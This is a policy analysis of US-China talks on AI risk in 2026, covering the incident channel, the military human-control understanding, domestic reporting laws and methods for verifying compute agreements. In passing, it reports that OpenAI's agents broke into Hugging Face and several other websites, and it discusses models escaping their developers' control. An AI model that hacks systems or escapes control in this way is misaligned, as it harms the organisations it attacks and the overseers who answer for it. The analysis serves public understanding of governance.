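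Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down, and none of them had a clear answer. Without one, the argument about losing the lead to China applies equally to any rule at any time, whether China is four months behind or 14. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warned during the moratorium debate that treating AI as a zero-sum struggle could stifle legitimate oversight "by casting it as unpatriotic". A supporter of preemption could answer both objections by naming a particular state law and estimating how many weeks it would delay a frontier developer.

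## What have the United States and China agreed about AI risk?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI risk and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Neither has promised the other that it will test, limit or delay any model. Their only written understanding about what must remain under human control dates from 2024 and concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2026 American officials announced a broader understanding on military AI, but no document released after the meeting that month contains it.

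### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments recognised in November 2023 that they needed formal talks on AI, and their officials held the first round in Geneva six months later. According to Asia Society, the National Security Council, which advises the president, led the American side with the State Department, and the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the science and industry ministries and the state planning agency took part in support.

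Geopolitechs argues that Beijing treated the Geneva talks much as it had treated climate talks, as a way to steady the whole US-China relationship, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI's risks. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, called the results modest.

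The most concrete result came that November in Lima, where Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted by Renshaw and Hunnicutt in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. Before the September 2026 summit, Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

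The commitment is narrow. A system that analysed radar data and warned a president of incoming missiles would not breach it, because the president would still make the decision. The statement also includes no way to verify that either side complies. The Geneva channel and the State Department post whose holder had helped to lead it both lapsed when the Trump administration took office.

### From Beijing to New York

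Days after Trump's May 2026 summit with Xi in Beijing, China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both feared terrorists and criminal gangs might misuse the technology. AI had come up only lightly at the summit, and neither government's official summary mentioned it, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

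Reuters reported on 21 July that the dialogue would open in September, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the US side. The same day, OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. This may have made the talks more urgent, but the two governments had already planned them.

Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expected the negotiators to agree on definitions of some basic terms, such as "frontier model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) thought that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race. They predicted that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI regardless of the talks, and the Commerce Department did so in November.

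Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September. They considered a system for notifying each other of major AI incidents that reach the level of national security, Lianhe Zaobao reported. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, counts this meeting as the first round of the new dialogue. That would explain why both governments referred to the "next" round when they announced the dialogue a few days later.

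The new leads, Bessent and He, have more political weight than the officials who met in Geneva and can probably get a quick answer from their presidents. But both are economic officials, and testing AI models is not their field.

### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the list's passage on AI. AI is the seventh of eight points in the Chinese list, which Xinhua published.

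| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" the US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides agreed to establish a China-US AI dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | "By November 2026" | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |
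| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The two texts agree on nearly everything of substance, partly because they contain little of it. Neither specifies the dialogue's topics or how often it will take place. Neither includes the national security threshold from the New York talks or a definition of a frontier model.

The visible disagreement was over what to call AI. Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, but said it respected the American wording and that all parties could discuss the matter and seek consensus, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. The Chinese list uses the ordinary word for artificial intelligence throughout.

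This matters less than it might seem, because the administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. But the term usually means a system far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an awkward incident could argue that the model involved was not super intelligence. A shared definition of an incident would remove that excuse, whichever term the two sides used.

At the same summit, the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication soon, which would add a second crisis channel (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The published texts do not specify which channel the governments would use if an AI agent damaged a military network.

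Afterwards both governments were careful not to promise too much. Trump said he did not want to "integrate" AI development with China, Lianhe Zaobao reported. Asked on 28 September whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026). He also called the dialogue integral to stable relations between the two countries, which fits Geopolitechs' reading of what Beijing had wanted from Geneva.

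In a New York speech on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Exchanging testing methods would go well beyond the September texts, but he described it as an expectation, not as something China had accepted.

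### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Much of what the press reported as an agreement on AI comes from remarks American officials made afterwards.

| Statement | Who made it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| The two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control | Xi | Xinhua's account of the meeting |
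| Humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes | Bessent | CNBC interview, 20 November |
| The two leaders agreed on some "joint guardrails" | Trump | White House press conference, 20 November |
| Both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes" | Trump | Remarks to Fox News after the summit |

Only the first of these comes from a government's published account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes. The account records what Xi proposed but not what Trump accepted. No written statement released after the talks included the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The White House did not respond when The Epoch Times asked about the agreement.

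Bessent also described the military understanding in more than one way. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

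These promises differ greatly in practice. A warship's gun that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for an order would break the first version, but probably not the other two. An air campaign in which a general approved the opening strike and software chose every later target would satisfy the last version but break the first. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

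Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. He welcomed the understanding, but thought that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations, even with a human still "involved". The United States is also investing in autonomy. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

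Trump's own statements are even vaguer, and he did not say what the joint guardrails were. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he told Fox News he was open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

His speech to the APEC leaders a day earlier had sounded much less open to rules, though news outlets quote one word of it differently. Bloomberg quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while VOA quotes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. The difference matters because a president who rejects only globalist regulation could still accept American rules, or a bargain with Beijing alone. "Globalist" is probably right, because VOA quotes more of the sentence, and Jornal do Comércio's *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle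 humano* (2026), published in Brazil on the day of the speech, has a headline about Trump refusing worldwide regulation. But "anything to control or stifle" could cover domestic rules too, so the speech was hostile to regulation in either version.

Bessent denied that competition would affect the military understanding, but in the same interview he blamed China for AI-enabled attacks, saying that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". His claim is wrong about the attack on Hugging Face. It is also a poor start for an incident channel, which will require each government to admit when its own country's models have caused harm.

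### What the incident channel still lacks

The leaders agreed to create the channel ten weeks ago, and the public still does not know:

- what counts as an incident
- who answers at each end
- what information each side has to share
- what either government must do after an alert.

Bessent added only that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". That line was for leaders trying to avoid a nuclear war, whereas an AI incident could be anything from a faulty chatbot to an attack on a power grid. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI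 safety talks*, Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked whether the text would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese government portal in the same way, officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from American servers and would have to decide whether Washington had ordered it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it was unclear how either government could assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack.

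A message through the channel could help if someone in Washington knew what had happened. OpenAI heard of the July attack from its victim, so in this example the Chinese government might well know first. If the channel only carried warnings from the country whose model had escaped, it would go unused when both sides needed it most. China would need to be able to ask questions through it and expect an answer.

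Chinese investigators would want the agents' logs and the name of the model, partly to find out whether the intruders were still inside. American officials might refuse, because the logs could show how the model finds weaknesses in software. Neither government has promised not to retaliate while the other investigates.

Misuse also raises the question of which side should send the warning. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, the Washington Examiner reported. By Bessent's description, the United States would report such an incident because the model was American, even though the people with the most to explain would have been in China.

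### Did the November round take place?

Both governments promised another round of the dialogue by the end of November, but it is unclear whether they held one. The Korea Times took the White House's wording to refer to the Shenzhen summit. Bessent seemed to agree when he said the meeting there would advance the dialogue, and Jornal do Comércio reported that the leaders were due to discuss the details of the incident channel there. If a conversation between the presidents counts as a round, the two sides met their deadline.

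Other evidence suggests that a separate session was planned. United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November, eight days after Shenzhen, and were preparing for it through their trade talks. On 24 November, Caixin still described the next round as set for that month. Neither government appears to have announced that the session took place or published any result. It may have happened quietly or been postponed.

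In the Caixin commentary, Gilad Abiri argued that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the two governments from exchanging views to comparing rules, which they have not yet agreed to do.

Trump and Xi are next due to meet in December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. The Chinese list from September says only that each president intends to attend the summit the other hosts. By early December, neither government seems to have announced any plans on AI for the Miami summit. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times before the Shenzhen summit that Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve talks on AI, but that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty was still "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

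## Does the difference in domestic rules make coordination on frontier AI harder?

The difference makes coordination somewhat harder, but the gaps the two legal systems share probably matter more. Neither country generally requires a developer to report that a model has escaped its control if nobody was hurt, and neither requires tests for catastrophic risk before release. These gaps limit what either government could tell the other or promise to do.

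### What each government would know

Governments can share only the incidents they know about through a channel like the one Trump and Xi agreed to in September. Paul Triolo, an analyst at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country was a likely trigger.

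Neither country's reporting rules reliably cover that trigger, as the Hugging Face attack showed, so the governments would often depend on the developer to report it voluntarily.

American reports also go to state offices. SB 53 allows but does not require California to pass them on to the federal government, so the official in Washington who runs the channel might receive them late or not at all. The CAC, by contrast, is a national body.

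Governments have other sources of information, including intelligence agencies and the companies themselves. OpenAI announced its agents' role without being ordered to, and Sam Altman asked the UN Security Council in September for fast, shared incident reporting (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). But OpenAI's announcement came five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, which would have been a long wait if the victim had been a foreign government.

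Analysts disagree about which incidents the channel should cover. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would also include accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research. Current law fits Chan's version much better. California's rules count injuries and China's count damage, so a research accident with no victim may fall outside both.

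### Can Washington promise what its laws do not require?

The easiest promises for governments to make are about their own conduct. Biden and Xi could affirm human control over nuclear weapons in 2024 without any law on AI companies because each commanded his country's armed forces. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, note that neither side's restraint depended on the other's. The leaders negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

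A government needs legal power over companies to keep promises about what they will do. If Trump agreed that every American frontier model would be tested for weapons-related abilities before release, he could not enforce the agreement, because federal testing is voluntary. Export controls let him restrict who may use a model, but they do not require anyone to test it. On 12 June 2026 the government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic withdrew its newly released model from the public. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but kept the more capable Mythos 5 restricted to approved American users.

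Beijing could turn a similar promise into a rule more quickly, because its ministries can issue binding measures without a vote in the legislature.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows what an international agreement covering private industry requires. Its members must ban chemical weapons in their own law and admit international inspectors to private chemical plants. The United States ratified it in 1997, and in 1998 Congress passed an act that set the terms for inspections, including warrants when an owner refuses entry. China, also a member, had issued regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995. Each country needed rules that bound its chemical companies, though their legal systems could differ. The US has binding rules on catastrophic risk from AI only in a few states, and China has none.

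An agreement with Beijing could also affect state law, depending on its form:

- **A treaty**, which needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, can override state law. But in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that some treaties have no effect in American courts until Congress passes a statute, and that the president cannot supply that effect alone.
- **An executive agreement**, which the president makes without the Senate, can sometimes override state law. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) the Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose Holocaust-era policies, because it interfered with the president's agreements with European governments.
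- **A joint statement or fact sheet**, like those from the September summit, leaves state law untouched.

*Garamendi* is a relevant precedent because the law in that case, like SB 53, was a California disclosure law. But the agreements in *Garamendi* settled claims against foreign companies, and presidents had made such settlements for two centuries with little objection from Congress. A president who used a deal with Xi to override SB 53 could not rely on a similar history. The deal would also have to conflict with SB 53, and an agreement to exchange testing methods would not.

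For now, then, state laws do not get in the way of an agreement, and they do little to help Washington keep one.

### How each side reads the other's rules

Chris McGuire led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing uses safety talks to seek the technology it needs to catch up. His main evidence is the 2024 meeting in Geneva, to which the US sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. The Carnegie Endowment describes the mismatch more neutrally, saying the two sides expected different conversations.

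Chinese accounts of the Geneva meeting are more positive. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, published by Tsinghua University, considers it constructive progress because it made AI a regular topic between the two governments. Sun values the fact that the meeting happened, while McGuire judged its technical content, so they could disagree about its value even if they agreed on what took place.

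Domestic rules give each side reasons to be suspicious of the other. The state-affiliated think tank CAICT filed hazardous chemicals under "content security" in its safety benchmark, in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. An American official could reasonably doubt that passing such a test is strong evidence about weapons risk. Washington's strictest binding AI rules are chip controls aimed partly at China, while American developers face no federal safety duties, so a Chinese official could conclude that "safety" is a pretext. Pakistan, a founding member of the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization, raised a similar concern at the Security Council in September, warning against safety measures becoming "instruments of denial of technology".

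Similar laws would remove some of these grounds for suspicion, but the rivalry over chips and military power would remain. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) reports that a Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between experts) run by Brookings and Tsinghua has survived periods of high tension through "mutual interest, not mutual trust". The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants cooperation to be reciprocal, with both sides exchanging information on incident reporting and model testing methods. Both countries would need to have such information to share.

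### Which forum?

The United States prefers to deal with China directly, while China wants the United Nations to be the main channel and has founded its own organisation. Their record in wider forums is less predictable than these preferences suggest.

| Text or body | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Signed | Stayed out |
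| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Stayed out | Signed |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| Vote to appoint the UN scientific panel, February 2026 | Against | In favour |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Stayed out | Founder |

The Paris statement committed its signatories to little. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civil uses of AI, not military ones. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reports that the signatories called for a "global dialogue" on governance and warned against market concentration. Britain, like the United States, declined to sign. A year later, at the summit in India, the United States signed a declaration based on voluntary measures, along with China and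 more than 80 other countries and organisations.

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025 without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence on risks and benefits, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting open to all member states. The following February, 117 countries voted to approve the panel's members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

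Domestic law does not explain this record. The US had no federal law on frontier models when it signed in 2023, refused in 2025 and signed again in 2026. The change of president and the wording of each text explain more. The Trump administration objects to anything that looks like an international authority over AI. Trump told the General Assembly in September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then wrote that the talks with China must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

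This disagreement limits how far a bilateral deal could be extended to other countries. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed to the Security Council that governments start with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and then create a global alert system. The US could agree to the first step with China alone, but a global verification body would be hard to reconcile with Kratsios's position. China was left out when the US and others launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, so it has little reason to treat Western-led forums as neutral.

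### The case that domestic rules matter little

Rivals have often made narrow agreements without having similar domestic rules. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) recounts that in the early 1960s American officials gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. In the Brookings interview *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* (Hass and Chan), Chan says that reducing shared risks from AI likewise "does not require broad trust, strategic alignment, or compromise on national interests".

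Nuclear testing is a good case to check this against, because it also involved verification. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves. But explosions of the same size produce different signals in different rock, and the United States suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit.

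In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The Americans put a cable down a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortened showed the size of the blast. The two governments then added on-site measurement to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which came into force in December 1990, sixteen years after they signed it.

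The example supports the optimists' main point, because two very different political systems agreed on a limit and verified compliance. It is much less encouraging about speed, and the conditions were easier in three ways. Both governments ran their own tests, so neither had to compel private companies to comply. The treaty limited one physical quantity, whereas the closest equivalent for AI, the number of operations used in training, is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Seismometers can also detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, while a data centre training a model looks from outside like any other busy data centre.

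Chan also warns of "safety arbitrage", a problem that nuclear tests did not pose, in which terrorists or criminals use whichever country's model has the weakest safeguards. If American law required strong safeguards against biological weapons and Chinese law did not, the weaker rule would put people in both countries at risk.

### Which topics could the two countries work on?

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 US and Chinese government and company documents, 30 of them Chinese, which they collected in April 2024. They extracted 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing them, and rated the overlap between the two countries on each subject as strong, moderate or weak. Two of the researchers rated each subject independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

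| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency to users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; discrimination | Model evaluations; outside audits; registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability |

The team recommended government talks on testing for dangerous capabilities and on keeping advanced models away from terrorists, and separate technical talks on the safety of commercial products. It found that both countries worried about stolen model weights, so they share an interest in security against hackers who work for neither government.

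The American part of the study is now dated. Government agencies supplied 161 of its 189 American passages, many of them from Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump has since revoked. The study also left out state and provincial rules. California, New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws that rely mainly on disclosure and risk assessment, two of the subjects where the study found the least overlap. The two countries' rules may therefore have moved further apart on the subjects that matter most for frontier models.

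Bucknall and colleagues considered whether joint work in four areas of AI safety research could advance dangerous capabilities, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or let one side sabotage the other. They relied on their judgment as specialists rather than on experiments. They judged verification research and agreed protocols, including a common definition of an AI incident, to be the safest areas. Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations looked riskier. For example, a test meant to bring out a model's full hacking ability could teach a rival how to get more from its own model.

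Their ranking is awkward for current diplomacy because Bessent hopes to exchange testing methods with China, and MacCarthy and Schonander also want the talks to cover testing. The two governments could avoid most of the danger by discussing how to run and report tests while keeping the hacking techniques and weapons questions to themselves.

### How could each side check the other?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the RAND think tank, combines a review of earlier work with 18 expert interviews. It covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. An inspecting country would need to confirm that the other country's declared uses of those chips followed the rules, and that it had no undeclared data centres.

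The paper describes six largely independent ways to do this:

- security features inside the chips that record what they compute
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use, which inspectors could compare with the declared work
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary spying.

The three technical methods would probably give the best evidence, but a determined government could get round them until engineers solve problems the paper lists. The three methods that depend on people could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work. Physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for missing technology, according to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

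Domestic law matters most for the verification methods that are closest to ready. Whistleblowers need legal protection, but SB 53 covers only certain employees and the FRONTIER Act covers none. An engineer in Shanghai who told a foreign government about a secret training run would risk prosecution for espionage. Inspectors would need a legal right to enter private data centres, and no American statute gives foreign officials that right for this purpose. The Chinese government could probably order companies to admit inspectors, though it could also order them to hide data centres.

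Verification would show only that a country had followed the agreed rule. Baker and colleagues stress that choosing a technical rule that reduces the risk is a separate, unsolved problem.

### What analysts expect

McGuire expects no effective agreement soon. He argues that Beijing will not accept real limits while it believes it can catch up, and that nobody could verify such limits anyway. He wants Washington to close the gaps in its chip controls and widen its lead from about eight months to 18 or 24, so that China has more to gain from a deal. Until then, he would limit any talks to safety. VOA reported that after the September summit he said the modest results might be close to the most the relationship could bear.

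Nuclear history only partly supports McGuire's argument. As he notes, the first American-Soviet agreements came in 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States was then well ahead in nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union accepted limits on its long-range missiles in 1972, after it had largely caught up. His claim that verification is impossible also goes further than Baker and colleagues' findings, which suggest that it is unreliable now but could improve with investment.

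The Brookings analysts expect small steps and think they are worth taking. Chan proposed non-binding guidelines for releasing frontier models, limited sharing of information about attempted misuse, and a hotline. Sisson expected no major breakthrough from the November talks but thought a modest agreement could lead to others. MacCarthy and Schonander reject arms control as a model. They favour what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, where each country adopts safeguards for its own reasons and tells the other what it has adopted.

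Parallel action avoids the verification problem, because neither side gives anything up in exchange for the other's restraint. It also makes domestic law more important, since without a bargain the only limits on developers would be those each country had chosen for itself.

### Which legal changes would help most?

A federal duty to report a loss of control, even when nobody is hurt, would probably help most. It would give US officials information to send through the incident channel. The July text of the FRONTIER Act contains such a duty, but Congress has not passed it, and Trump could veto it. Companies may also resist if their reports could reach Beijing. Congress could reduce that worry by letting officials share only basic facts, such as the target, the time and whether the attack is over.

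China would need a matching duty on developers that also covered models they use only internally. The CAC could extend its incident measures, or officials could add the duty to the mandatory standard on AI agents that they are drafting. But China's AI rules mostly apply to services offered to the public, and the government is pressing companies to adopt agents quickly. Requiring developers to report every escape would slow adoption.

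Mandatory tests for catastrophic risk would let each government make commitments about its companies. In the United States, this would take an act of Congress that the White House would have to accept. China could add weapons-related questions to the safety standard that chatbots already have to meet. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the standard's drafters included the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons in a 2024 version and then removed it. Neither country could yet write a reliable test for loss of control, so the first requirements would have to focus on weapons and hacking.

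Stronger whistleblower protection would be the simplest change in the United States, because Congress could add it to the FRONTIER Act without creating a new agency. But it would help China check American compliance more than it would help the United States check China's, and that would be hard to defend in the Senate unless China offered inspections or some other access in return.
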